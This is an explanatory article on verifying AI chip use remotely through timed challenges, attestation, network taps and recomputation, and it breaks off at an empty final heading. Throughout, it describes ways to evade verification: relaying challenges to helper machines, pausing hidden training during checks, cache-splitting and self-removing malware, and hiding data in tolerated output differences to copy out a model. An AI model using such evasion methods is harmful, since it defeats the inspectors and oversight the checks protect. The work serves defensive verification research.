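# Verifying AI Chip Use by Response Time: Detecting Remote Execution and Idle Capacity

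## What a timed challenge can reveal about a chip

Response-time verification is a proposed way to check remotely how an organization uses its AI chips. A verifier sends a chip an unpredictable task and times the answer. For example, an operator might run 1,000 GPUs, the processors developers use to train and run most large AI models, and declare that 400 are idle and the other 600 do only permitted work, such as answering users' questions with an approved model. The verifier is in another country, has no staff on site and does not trust the declaration. It might be a regulator, a treaty partner or a customer who has rented the whole cluster.

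Governments have several reasons to want such evidence. The United States controls exports of high-end AI chips, but *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can currently tell where an exported chip is or who owns it. It adds that cloud companies may want to show that no customer used their chips for an unreported training run. A treaty that paused the training of new models would further increase demand for such evidence. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) discusses checks meant to establish that chips only run permitted models (inference) and train nothing. Such tools are not ready to deploy, and in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) thinks a pause agreed today would probably mean shutting down data centers.

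A timed challenge needs only a network connection, a clock and a program that existing GPUs can run. The verifier cannot rely on the GPU's own usage counters. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) notes that whoever controls the surrounding computer can reset, forge or suppress them. Even Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-center GPU, has no sealed log. A chip could instead sign reports about itself with a secret key held inside it. Meters built into the chip are further off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a rating of "low technological readiness" for on-chip mechanisms, with no functional prototypes.

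### The parts of a response time

A GPU has thousands of arithmetic units that work in parallel and draw their data from fast memory mounted beside the processor. This on-device memory is called VRAM, or HBM on data-center chips. A standard H100 has 80 gigabytes of it and can read it at about 3,000 gigabytes per second. The GPU sits in a host computer, which has its own processor and a larger, slower memory. A link called PCIe connects the two and carries at most about 64 gigabytes per second in each direction on an H100. The GPU therefore takes roughly 3 milliseconds to read a 10-gigabyte block from its own memory and 160 milliseconds to read it from host memory. Faster links such as NVLink often connect GPUs in the same server, so reading from a neighboring GPU's memory can be faster than reading from the host's.

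The response time that the verifier measures is a sum:

T = N + C + ε

N is the round-trip time, the time the challenge and the answer spend on the network. C is the time the computation takes, including any wait for data to arrive from memory. ε is random variation from network congestion or from other programs sharing the machine.

The verifier observes only T, the sum of travel time and computation time. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) uses the same sum and notes that an operator who finds a quicker way to compute the answer, or who overclocks the chip, can place the chip farther away and still return the answer at the expected moment. Extra travel time can also go unnoticed if the computation's duration varies a lot.

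### Distance

The speed of light limits how far a signal can travel in the time saved. In optical fiber, a signal covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), uses this speed to bound a chip's distance. If a one-way trip takes T milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × T kilometers away. If the operator forwards the challenge to a helper machine, the signal has to cover the extra distance out and back, so 1 millisecond of extra round trip allows a helper up to 100 kilometers away, and 10 milliseconds allows one up to 1,000 kilometers away. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* puts the trip from coast to coast in the United States at about 20 milliseconds.

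Each millisecond that a remote helper saves on the computation lets it sit another 100 kilometers from the declared chip. If a challenge occupies a GPU for one second, a helper that finishes it 1% faster gains 10 milliseconds, enough to sit 1,000 kilometers away. Long computations are therefore a poor way to measure distance, unless the verifier knows very precisely how fast the best available hardware can do them.

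The rule also assumes that the challenge passes through the declared site on its way to the helper. If the operator can route it directly to a helper closer to the verifier, the helper's answer may even arrive early. The response time bounds the distance from the verifier to whichever machine computed the answer.

A late answer is much weaker evidence of distance than an early one is of closeness, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. IAPS describes a packet from Moscow to New York that might travel 11,050 kilometers, though the cities are only about 7,500 kilometers apart. It also found that messages took about as long between Seoul and Shanghai as between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times farther from Seoul than Shanghai is. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), a protocol for proving location over the internet, models delay as a linear function of distance plus random noise,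 but notes that real delays are not directly proportional to distance.

The rule fails at short range because a helper 100 meters away adds only one microsecond of travel time, which is too small to detect against ordinary internet noise. Nvidia is preparing a location check, and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That may be enough to catch a chip smuggled abroad, but it isn't enough to distinguish between two GPUs in the same rack.

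### Setting the time limit

The verifier has to choose a time limit for answers. A tighter limit rejects more relayed answers, but it also rejects more legitimate answers delayed by network congestion.

Suppose honest answers take 100 milliseconds on average, with a bell-shaped spread and a standard deviation of 3 milliseconds, and relaying adds 5 milliseconds. With a limit of 110 milliseconds, the verifier wrongly fails only about 1 honest answer in 2,300, but it also catches only 5% of the relayed ones. With a limit of 105, it catches half of the relayed answers but wrongly fails 5% of the honest ones. A verifier that challenges 1,000 GPUs once a minute collects 1.44 million answers a day, so even the 110-millisecond limit produces about 600 false alarms daily.

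IAPS considered the strictest option in this trade-off, which is to assume that an adversary's signals might travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. No adversary can send signals faster than that. But IAPS judged from some experiments with real network delays that honest chips close to the server would often respond too slowly to prove they were nearby, perhaps more than half the time.

Averaging repeated answers greatly reduces random noise. In the example above, the average of 100 answers has a standard deviation of only 0.3 milliseconds, so a 5-millisecond relay delay is easy to detect. Monfared and colleagues use a verifier that subtracts a fixed network allowance from each round, averages the results and compares the average with a limit. They set no formal statistical thresholds and did not measure rates of false alarms or missed cheating. Averaging is less effective when answers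 are not independent, and congestion can slow many in a row. It also can't detect a helper that computes 5 milliseconds faster than the declared chip, because the faster computation offsets the relay delay in every round.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) provides the best example of measured error rates in the neighboring literature, though it uses electric current instead of response time. Kimpson clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He fitted a detector only to declared work (idling and inference) and set its threshold so that 5% of a separate set of declared recordings would exceed it. To avoid reacting to brief spikes, the monitor raised an alarm only when three of five consecutive five-second windows exceeded the threshold. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference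 and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. That is a strong result for a single GPU, but the same rate across 1,000 GPUs would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day, a crude estimate because it is based on one alarm.

Kimpson also showed how an operator can attack the threshold. When he slipped 18 windows of training into the 340 used to set the threshold, detection of one hidden training run fell to zero, and no alarm warned the verifier. The equivalent attack on a timed challenge would be to answer slowly while the verifier is measuring normal response times.

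*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that a technical mismatch does not show whether the cause was cheating or malfunction, and an operator who knows this can blame the equipment. The post also notes that an operator who must stay hidden loses if a random check exposes it even once. A check that catches a cheat 5% of the time has a more than 99% chance of doing so at least once in 100 independent tries. The verifier then has to show that the late answer had no innocent cause, which is easier with a long record than with a single reading.

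### Four separate questions

When a correct answer arrives in time, it is tempting to conclude that the chip is present and free. That conclusion runs together four questions:

1. Did some machine do the work?
2. What class of chip did it?
3. Did this particular chip do it?
4. Did the chip have capacity left over?

Timed challenges are most reliable for showing that a calculation was done. The verifier picks a fresh random input, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance, and chooses a task that has no known shortcut and whose result takes little computation to check. A correct answer then shows that some machine, somewhere, did the calculation after the verifier sent the challenge.

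The time limit adds some evidence about the class of chip. Large matrix multiplications, which make up the bulk of the arithmetic in AI, run far faster on a recent GPU than on an ordinary processor, so a tight limit rules out slow hardware. It does not rule out newer and faster GPUs, or several older ones sharing a task that divides easily. Monfared and colleagues propose a supplementary test based on rounding errors, which differ slightly between GPU models performing the same decimal arithmetic. These errors identify only the model, so any GPU of that model would pass. The researchers deliberately allow this substitution.

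For many purposes, a verifier needs to know that a particular chip answered, not just one of the same model. Tee and Happel describe an operator who moves the registered chip elsewhere and leaves a decoy to answer. A decoy of the same model takes the same time, so response time alone cannot expose the swap. The verifier needs something that only the registered chip can produce, such as a signature made with its secret key or a measurement of the tiny physical differences that manufacturing leaves between chips.

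Detecting spare capacity is harder still. A GPU can solve a small puzzle on time with a tenth of its arithmetic units while the rest train a model. To test the rest, the verifier must send a task that needs the whole chip and set the time limit close to the chip's top speed, so that any competing program causes a delay. Even then, the verifier learns only that another program is running, not what kind. On the 600 GPUs that run an approved model, honest inference would slow the answer just as hidden training would. Kimpson's sensor could distinguish the two because they draw current in different patterns. A response time is a single number and carries much less information about the kind of work.

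### Two kinds of outsourcing

An operator can have another machine answer the challenge while the declared GPU is busy training or is no longer in the building. Security researchers call this a relay or proxy attack, and knew it from ordinary computers long before anyone applied timing tests to GPUs. The relay adds travel time, but how useful that delay is for detection depends on where the other machine is and how fast it computes. As another possible defense, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes monitoring the uplink that connects a data center to the outside world. A challenge forwarded to a distant machine would have to cross that link, but one forwarded to the next rack would not.

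Alternatively, the operator can rent GPUs in someone else's cloud, train the forbidden model there and leave its own 1,000 chips exactly as declared. The right chip then answers every challenge correctly and on time. More precise timing would not expose the training, because the declaration about those chips is true. The operator has violated a ban on its training the model, but not a limit on what these 1,000 GPUs do.

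The remedy in that case is a wider accounting of chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates the task of checking that all use of known AI data centers is accounted for from the task of checking that nobody has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. If the rented cloud is a known site under the same agreement, its owner has to explain the training run. If it is hidden, the verifier must find it by other means, and the paper suggests whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies.

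### Two problems of idle capacity

Some of the 400 GPUs declared idle may be secretly training a model. The operator's best tactic is to suspend the training when a challenge arrives, answer at full speed and then resume. If a one-second challenge arrives every minute, the hidden job still runs for 59 seconds out of 60. Pausing adds almost no further delay if the challenge needs only arithmetic, because the half-trained model can stay in on-device memory. If the challenge also needs the memory, the operator has to move the model out and back, and moving 64 gigabytes over PCIe takes at least a second each way. Residency tests use this delay to detect hidden jobs. The verifier fills on-device memory with its own data and sets a time limit that the operator can meet only if the data is still there.

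A few idle GPUs could also answer challenges on behalf of many busy ones. If the verifier sends each of the 1,000 GPUs a one-second challenge once a minute, and staggers them, about 17 challenges are in progress at any time. An operator with 30 spare GPUs could use the other 970 for hidden work and seldom lack a free GPU to answer a challenge. The spare GPUs are in the same hall, so the distance rule would not expose them.

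Challenging all 1,000 GPUs at the same moment would use up the spares. Reuel and colleagues mention a related way to verify that a buyer has not resold or dispersed a large purchase, which is to set a puzzle so large that only many chips in one place could finish it in the time allowed. Simultaneous challenges interrupt honest operators' permitted work on every chip at once. They also don't rule out help from chips outside the declared 1,000, such as an unregistered cluster in the next building, a few microseconds away.

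## Timing tests on ordinary computers, 2004 to 2022

Security researchers began using timed challenges in the early 2000s to find malware on small, cheap devices. An infected device may return a false report about its software, and many of these small devices have no protected key for signing a report that a verifier could trust. Software-based attestation obtains evidence about a device's identity or state without such a key. The verifier sets a calculation that a clean device can finish by a known time, but that an infected one will finish late or get wrong.

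### A checksum that tampering slows down

SWATT, a scheme from 2004, checks the memory of a simple microcontroller. Li, Hu and colleagues, in *Practical Analysis Framework for Software-based Attestation Scheme*, describe the steps that schemes of this type have in common:

1. The verifier, which has a copy of what the device's memory should contain, sends a random challenge and starts a clock.
2. The device feeds the challenge into a random number generator, which produces a sequence of memory addresses.
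3. The device reads those addresses in order and mixes the contents of each into a running checksum.
4. The device returns the final checksum. The verifier computes the same checksum from its copy and accepts the answer if the two match and the response time is within the limit.

Malware takes up memory, so it has to overwrite something that the checksum may read. To return the right answer, it must save the original contents elsewhere and test before every read whether it has changed that address. SWATT's main loop has only 16 instructions, so a single extra test makes it 13% slower. The full checksum takes about 1.8 seconds on a clean device, and an infected device would answer more than 0.2 seconds late.

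Because the addresses are chosen at random, some are read many times before others are read at all. Covering all 16,384 addresses of the program memory takes roughly 160,000 reads on average. SWATT makes 320,000, so the chance of missing even one address is at most about 1 in 16,000.

Reading the whole memory of a PC this way would take far too long. *Pioneer* (Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, 2005), which ran on an Intel Pentium IV Xeon processor, has the PC run a small program that computes a checksum of itself. If the answer is right and on time, the verifier trusts that program to check a larger application and start it. The checksum also includes the address of the instruction the processor is executing and the address it is reading, so malware can't simply run from one place and compute the checksum over a clean copy in another. The computation alternates additions with XOR, a bitwise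 operation. Changing the order of such a sequence almost always changes the result, so an attacker can't split the work among parallel parts of the processor.

These schemes depend on three assumptions. The verifier must know the device's exact hardware, or it can't predict how quickly an uncompromised device would respond. The checksum code must be the fastest possible, because an attacker with a faster version could use the time saved to hide malware. And the device must get no help from another machine.

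### VIPER's defense against relays

A relay violates the assumption that the tested machine gets no outside help, because a faster machine can compute the checksum over a clean copy of the memory. A longer checksum makes local tampering easier to detect, since the delay from the extra instructions accumulates, but it also gives the relay more time to return the answer.

Li, McCune and Perrig (2011), in *VIPER*, went the other way and made each exchange very short. Their verifier is a program on a PC's main processor, and it checks the software inside attached devices such as network adapters. Call the device's computation time C, as before, and the round trip between the device and its helper R. An honest answer takes C plus the travel time between verifier and device. A relayed answer takes the same travel time plus R, plus whatever time the helper needs to compute. The researchers assumed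 the worst, a helper that computes instantly, so a relayed answer is late by

R − C

The verifier can detect the relay only if this difference is larger than the measurement noise. If C is shorter than the fastest possible round trip to a helper, no amount of computing power will help the attacker.

The researchers tested this on a Netgear network adapter with two 200-megahertz processors. They measured the exchanges from the PC's main processor, averaging 200 trials of each:

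| Exchange | Response time in nanoseconds |
|---|---|
| Message to the adapter and back, with no checksum | 1,375 |
| Honest answer | 2,202 |
| Fastest relay possible in theory (calculated) | 2,527 |
| Relay that the researchers built | 43,720 |

The checksum itself therefore took 827 nanoseconds. The theoretical relay needs at least 1,152 nanoseconds, the time to send the smallest usable network packet over a one-gigabit link once in each direction. That leaves a margin of 325 nanoseconds, which is ample when honest answers have a standard deviation of 4 nanoseconds. The researchers built their relay by connecting two computers with a single cable and having the second reply without computing anything. This relay was still about 20 times slower than an honest answer.

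They also made the relay send more data. The checksum consists of 26 values, and the adapter returns only one per exchange. The next challenge determines which one, and it arrives just before the answer is due, so a helper has to send back every value that has changed.

A faster device inside the same PC could also act as the helper. To prevent this, VIPER proposes checking the fastest device first and keeping it busy with the checking program until the verifier has finished with all the slower ones. The researchers could not get enough information about a complete PC to try this.

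Because 827 nanoseconds is too little time to check the whole program, VIPER repeats the exchange hundreds of times, and the full procedure takes about 2 milliseconds. To avoid pauses between exchanges, the researchers doubled the computation in each one, which made each exchange longer than the theoretical minimum for a relay. This version would catch the relay they built, but not necessarily the fastest one that the hardware allows. They considered the gap minor because an attacker on the internet is usually at least a millisecond away, but an operator of AI chips can put the helper much closer, in the next rack.

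VIPER also depends on a trusted verifier inside the PC. A foreign inspector has no trusted verifier there, and internet delays vary by milliseconds, which is thousands of times the 325-nanosecond margin.

### MITRE's tests on an office network

In *New Results for Timing-Based Attestation*, Kovah, Kallenberg and colleagues at MITRE, an American research organization, tested timing across a real network in 2012. They wrote a checksum for Windows PCs, similar to Pioneer's, that made 2.5 million passes through its loop in about 110 milliseconds. The test machines were 31 identical Dell desktops, separated from the verifier by 10 network links joined by six switches and three routers.

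The researchers then attacked their own system with a modified program that forged the right checksum. It took 1.7% longer on average, or almost 2 milliseconds. The unmodified program's response times varied much less than that, with a standard deviation of 0.44 milliseconds on the most variable PC and at most 0.14 on the others.

To test the effect of distance, they moved two of the PCs to points 1, 2, 3, 8 and 10 links from the verifier. One router made almost no difference, but response times rose once the path included three routers. They concluded that a single range of acceptable times could serve the whole site, with its lower limit measured at the nearest point and its upper limit at the farthest.

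The team also checked whether limits measured on one PC would cause false alarms on another. They set the limits at three standard deviations above and below the average response time of about 200 answers. In the published comparisons, between 0 and 9 of roughly 190 honest answers from another PC fell outside these limits. No PC had more than two such answers in a row, so a rule requiring three in a row would have raised no false alarms in this data. The team did not give a detection rate for that rule, though the attack produced a clearly separate band of response times. The results are good evidence that timing can reveal a modified program among identical machines on one well-run network.

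The timing test did much worse against relays. The researchers had one PC forward its challenge to another on the same local network, and averaged 100 answers in each condition. Forwarding between two PCs of the same model raised the response time from 109.9 to 111.5 milliseconds. Forwarding from a slower laptop to the desktop lowered it from 128.3 to 111.3 milliseconds, because the desktop's faster computation saved far more time than the relay added. An attacker could hide this 17-millisecond gain by holding the answer back until the expected time.

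Kovah and colleagues thought VIPER's method would be hard to apply here unchanged, since the relay added only about a millisecond. They suggested watching the local network instead. A PC should do nothing else while it computes the checksum, so any message it exchanges with another machine during that time is suspicious. The proposal to monitor a data center's uplink follows similar reasoning, but the MITRE version would also need to cover traffic between neighboring machines.

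The researchers also built an attack that avoided the timing test. The malware removed itself when a challenge arrived, let the clean program answer, and used a Windows scheduling feature to reinstall itself right after. Such an attack requires warning that a check is about to start, an unchecked place to hide, and a way to return. An operator who suspends hidden training during a challenge has all three, unless the challenge also fills the memory. The researchers proposed running the check on several processors and finishing at staggered, unpredictable times, so that a check would still be running if the malware returned too early.

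### Timing a security chip

Many PCs contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that holds a secret key and signs reports about which software the computer started. It also has a clock, so Kovah and colleagues tried using it to time the checksum without network delay. On 32 PCs with the same model of TPM, the chips counted different numbers of ticks for the same work, so the verifier would need a separate baseline for each machine. The two clock readings also added more than a second to a checksum that took a tenth of a second.

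A TPM's signature shows which chip answered but not where it is. *Catching the Cuckoo*, by Fink, Sherman and colleagues, considers a public kiosk, such as a voting terminal, that a thief has replaced with a fake. The thief keeps the real kiosk elsewhere, and the fake forwards every challenge to it and returns its signatures. As a defense, the paper proposes a smart card that sends the TPM 200 challenges, checks the signatures and compares the total time with earlier measurements. Later proposals for locating AI chips also combine a signature with a time limit.

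The researchers measured several hundred runs of 200 challenges between a computer and its TPM, and 1,600 runs between a computer and a smart card. From the combined variation, they calculated that 0.82 milliseconds of extra delay over a whole run would be detectable at the 95% confidence level. The thief would have to forward about 1.5 megabytes in that time, which requires a connection of 14.8 gigabits per second. They concluded that a thief would need a cable, which an inspector could see. The delay limit also restricts distance, because 0.82 milliseconds spread over 200 challenges allows only about 4 microseconds of extra travel per challenge, enough for roughly 400 meters of optical fiber.

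These figures are predictions from two separate measurements. The team never ran the full path from smart card to TPM or built a relay. The calculation also used only the largest cluster of times. Of the TPM runs they tabulated, 351 fell in that cluster and 45 fell in a second cluster that was 4 milliseconds slower, probably because the operating system had interrupted the test. With a tolerance of 0.82 milliseconds, the test would mistake all 45 for relays, a false alarm rate of more than 10%. The researchers acknowledged that false alarms were likely and left measuring them to later work.

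### Objections and formal answers

Glenn Wurster and colleagues found a way to defeat the checksum without slowing it down. Many processors keep recently used instructions in one small, fast memory (a cache) and recently used data in another. In *Secure Remote Attestation*, Jakobsson (2018) explains how an attacker can make the same address lead to different contents in each cache. The checksum then reads a clean copy of the program as data while the processor executes a malicious copy as instructions. Both copies appear to be at the correct address, and the attacker can make the switch before the clock starts.

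Jonathon Giffin and colleagues responded with a checksum that rewrites parts of its own code as it runs. If the processor is executing a different copy from the one the checksum reads and changes, the result will be wrong. Jakobsson proposed a checksum program large enough to fill the processor's second-level cache, so that an attacker's extra copy would push part of the program out into slower memory. He calculated that 4,000 of the resulting cache misses on a 3.4-gigahertz processor would add about half a millisecond, roughly twice the usual variation on a local network.

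It is harder to show that the checksum code is the fastest possible. The VIPER researchers called this an open problem for any program of appreciable complexity. The MITRE team tuned its code by trial and error and could not guarantee that either its checksum or its attack was optimal. If someone later finds a faster method, attackers can use the time saved, possibly without the verifier knowing.

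Formal frameworks made the requirements more precise. One by Frederik Armknecht and colleagues limits how much a cheating device can gain from predictable memory contents, weak random numbers or answers computed in advance. Li, Hu and colleagues added network delay. Their time limit must be long enough for an honest answer on a slow network, yet too short for a relay when the network is fast. Both are possible only if

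C + (N_max − N_min) < R_min

where N_max and N_min are the longest and shortest round trips between verifier and device, and R_min is the shortest round trip between device and helper. As in VIPER, the helper computes instantly.

VIPER's three-step version meets this condition, because 827 nanoseconds is less than 1,152 and travel time inside the PC hardly varies. MITRE's checksum fails it by a wide margin, because the computation takes 110 milliseconds and a relay takes only about 1.5. Li, Hu and colleagues also examined SCUBA, a scheme for wireless sensors with round trips of about 22 to 51 milliseconds. No time limit could work for SCUBA, because it would have to be above 51 milliseconds to accept honest answers and below 44 to exclude relays, even before adding the scheme's 2.9 seconds of computation.

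Like the distance rule, the condition fails if the helper can answer the verifier directly. An operator who controls a data center's network can easily arrange this.

The same analysis found a weakness in VIPER's short exchanges. Each one updates only 3 of the 26 stored checksum values, which could leave at least 23 of the processor's registers, its fastest storage, free for an attacker. Keeping a test short enough to exclude a relay may therefore leave part of the device unoccupied.

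Virgil Gligor and Maverick Woo addressed optimality in 2019 by replacing the hand-tuned checksum with a polynomial:

H = Σ (vᵢ ⊕ sᵢ) · xⁱ mod p

Here vᵢ is the i-th word of the device's memory, sᵢ is a number derived from the challenge, ⊕ is XOR, x is a random number and p is a prime. The usual way to compute the sum is Horner's rule, which repeatedly multiplies a running total by x and adds the next term. Gligor and Woo proved that, except with a tiny probability, nobody can get the right answer with less time or memory than a known minimum. The proof applies to an abstract computer on which every instruction takes one unit of time. For a large memory, the calculation can take minutes.

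In *TrustCheckpoints*, Doku and Dinda (2025) applied the polynomial to a real ARM board, checking 192 kilobytes of memory in 9.6 seconds. Across 50 runs of each kind, they detected every attack that moved at least one word per pass to other memory. False alarm rates ranged from 0 to 9%, depending on the attack and the statistical test. However, their verifier was a trusted device attached by cable.

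### SAGE brings the method to GPUs

In *SAGE*, Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022) adapted the self-checking program to the Nvidia A100, a data-center GPU, to let a customer run a program on it without malware altering the program or reading its data. The verifier runs on the host computer in an Intel SGX enclave, a protected area that the operating system can't read or change. An outside party checks the enclave remotely, and the enclave times the GPU over the short connection inside the machine.

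The customer still has to trust the processor and its enclave, the GPU hardware, and Nvidia's driver and supporting software, which run outside the enclave. The researchers suggest moving the driver into the enclave but have not done so. They allow for an attacker with physical access to the server, but not one who tampers with the GPU chip. The verifier must also know the exact GPU model and its clock speed.

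The checksum occupies the entire GPU. It uses all 108 of the A100's processor groups and every available register, and it does other parts of the calculation while waiting for data from memory. Nvidia publishes little about the A100's native instructions, so the team worked out their format and wrote the critical code directly in them. This code ran at 99% of the chip's peak rate, much faster than the version Nvidia's own tools produced. Any other program running at the same time should therefore delay the checksum noticeably. The GPU compute puzzles of 2026 use the same principle.

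In 100 runs, the checksum took 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0009. The researchers set the limit 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at 0.4964 seconds, and expected a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%. They then added one do-nothing instruction to the loop, which runs 100,000 times. The average rose to 0.4977 seconds, and the fastest run took 0.4966 seconds, just over the limit. The enclave's processor needed 102 seconds to compute the same checksum for comparison.

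That result comes from a version without self-modifying code. SAGE needs such code to stop an attacker from running a modified copy elsewhere in memory. On the A100, a program's rewritten instructions take effect only if it overflows the instruction cache. This required a much longer loop and cut performance to 75% of peak, leaving spare capacity that an attacker might use. An additional inner loop restored full performance, but then the GPU took 12.4 seconds and the enclave's processor took 39 minutes. Ivanov and colleagues considered that impractical and suggested that Nvidia could solve the problem by adding an instruction to clear the cache.

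The researchers did not test a relay. For several GPUs in one machine, they recommend VIPER's approach of checking the fastest first and keeping it occupied. For a GPU in another machine, they propose shortening the checksum until the network delay becomes visible. But a single pass through the loop takes about 5 microseconds, four times as long as the fastest relay in VIPER's calculation. At the half-second length they measured, a relay that added 1 millisecond to reach an identical A100 would pass more than nine times in ten, if response times follow the bell curve they assumed. That delay would allow the second GPU to be up to 100 kilometers away.

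## Proposals for verifying AI chips, 2024 to 2026

Researchers have proposed three sources of evidence for checking AI chips: timed challenges, reports that a chip signs about its own work, and records of network traffic and power use from devices around the chip. Baker and colleagues combine the last two with human sources in a scheme of six layers, so that an operator who defeats one layer still has to get past the others. The scheme has no separate layer for timed challenges. One layer consists of security features built into the chips, two consist of devices attached to them (network taps and sensors), and three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and intelligence agencies.

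### Reports signed by the chip

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into AI hardware to serve a policy goal. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes four: reports on what a chip has computed, proof of which chips connect to each other, location checks, and licenses a chip needs to run. The function may be in a network card or switch instead of the GPU, and some versions would need only a software update.

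The verifier must be able to tell a real report from a forged one. Attestation makes this possible in four steps:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip and vouches for the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures.
2. When the chip starts, a process called secure boot checks its firmware (the low-level code that controls it) and runs only versions that the manufacturer has signed.
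3. The verifier sends the chip a random number, so that the operator can't reuse an old report.
4. The chip signs this number together with a description of its firmware, and the verifier checks the signature.

Nvidia's H100 already has keys fused in at manufacture, secure boot and attestation, according to the survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. These features support confidential computing, which lets a cloud customer run a program on a GPU without the cloud company being able to read or alter it. The survey says this protection covers only one GPU at a time, but that limit may be out of date, because the survey relies on a 2024 source that expected Nvidia's next generation to support several.

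The H100's usage counters are unreliable, and attestation doesn't make up for this. A signed report can show which firmware the chip runs, but not how much arithmetic it has done. Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and according to the survey, they are the weakest basis for measuring chip use when the operator is hostile.

A meter would also have to add up the work of thousands of chips without counting any of it twice. The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format common in training, so a single chip would need more than 300 years to reach the threshold.

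*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes flexHEG, a separate device with two parts. A guarantee processor, with an open design that outsiders can audit, monitors the AI chip and checks its work against agreed rules. A secure enclosure protects the hardware and either shows signs of tampering or permanently disables the chip when someone breaks in. In one version, the guarantee processor replaces the network card, so data going to and from the chip has to pass through it, and the verifier doesn't need to trust the chip's internal workings.

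Operations can be counted without exposing the workload. Multiplying two 10,000 by 10,000 matrices takes about 2 trillion operations, whatever numbers they contain. The guarantee processor can therefore inspect the work locally and sign only the total, or only a statement that the total is below the limit. O'Gara and colleagues would extend such private reports to the training data and methods, and would let auditors test a model without seeing its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The same records could show that a chip did no hidden training, if the declared work accounts for everything it did. A trusted meter would show directly whether a chip was idle, while a timed challenge gives only indirect evidence.

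Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the hardware to all leading chip designs would take 1 to 4 years, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work. They want the system ready by 2027, but even if work had started when they published in April 2025, it would have been ready in 2029 at the earliest.

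They therefore also consider adding devices to existing chips. A guarantee processor in a spare PCIe slot could read the GPU's memory directly, though a sophisticated operator might falsify the data on the way. Nvidia's confidential computing, which is designed to keep other devices out, also blocked such reads at the time. New firmware would be faster to deploy, but its security would depend on protections already in the chip, which someone with physical access may be able to defeat.

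Rival governments would also suspect each other's chips. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya recommends that researchers put little effort into building chips that both sides can trust. Researchers have sabotaged a chip just by changing the impurities that manufacturers add to its silicon, which leaves the layout the same and is hard to detect even with an electron microscope. Arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build mutually trusted electronics for nuclear inspections, and Cankaya writes that they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. This matters less when the verifier already trusts the manufacturer, as the US government might when it tracks exported Nvidia chips.

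### Network taps and recomputation

Cankaya's alternative is to record the traffic that enters and leaves a group of GPUs. A network tap copies this traffic. On optical fiber, the tap can be a piece of fused glass that diverts some of the light into a second fiber, which inspectors can examine much more easily than a chip. The traffic contains trade secrets and customers' data, so the verifier receives only a commitment to it:

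1. The tap computes a hash of each batch of traffic, a short code that changes if any part of the data changes but doesn't reveal the data. It sends the hash to the verifier.
2. The operator stores the traffic itself and a declaration of the work it belongs to.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator feeds the matching data into isolated computers inside its own data center.
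4. Those computers check the data against the hashes, rerun the declared computation and compare the results. They release only a short verdict.

The operator can't change the data after the tap has sent the hash, and doesn't know in advance which samples the verifier will choose. To prevent either side from rigging the rerun, Cankaya proposes at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Their results must match before any result leaves the room. The verifier needs to check only a sample of the records. If 3,000 random samples all pass, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the records are false, regardless of how many records there are.

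The rerun has to reproduce the original output very closely, because the operator could hide messages in any differences that the verifier tolerates. A GPU may add numbers in a different order when it handles more requests at once, which slightly changes the rounding. Cankaya would have the operator record the number of requests in each batch, the chip model, the software versions and how the work was split among GPUs.

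*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) puts the hidden capacity at about 0.1 bits per token, the word fragment that a language model produces at each step. If 200,000 GPUs each produced 2,000 tokens a second, the operator could send out 40 megabits a second, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that every GPU is busy and that the operator controls every output. Exact reruns would eliminate most of the hidden capacity.

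The same researchers designed a gateway to stop messages hidden elsewhere in the traffic. It overwrites unused fields in each network packet and releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that neither those fields nor the timing can carry information. They have tested it only as a software simulation, at about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits a second.

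In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps at the edge of a data center cost less than 0.01% as much as the data center itself, compared with about 0.2 to 1.5% for optical taps on the much faster links inside. The German stock exchange already uses similar equipment to record trading. An edge tap makes it hard for the operator to send instructions in or take results out without leaving a record, but it doesn't record work that stays in the building, and it fails if the operator has another way to communicate, such as a hidden radio. The engineering firm Amodo describes a pilot system it is building to combine taps with recomputation in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*.

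### Bandwidth limits and power sensors

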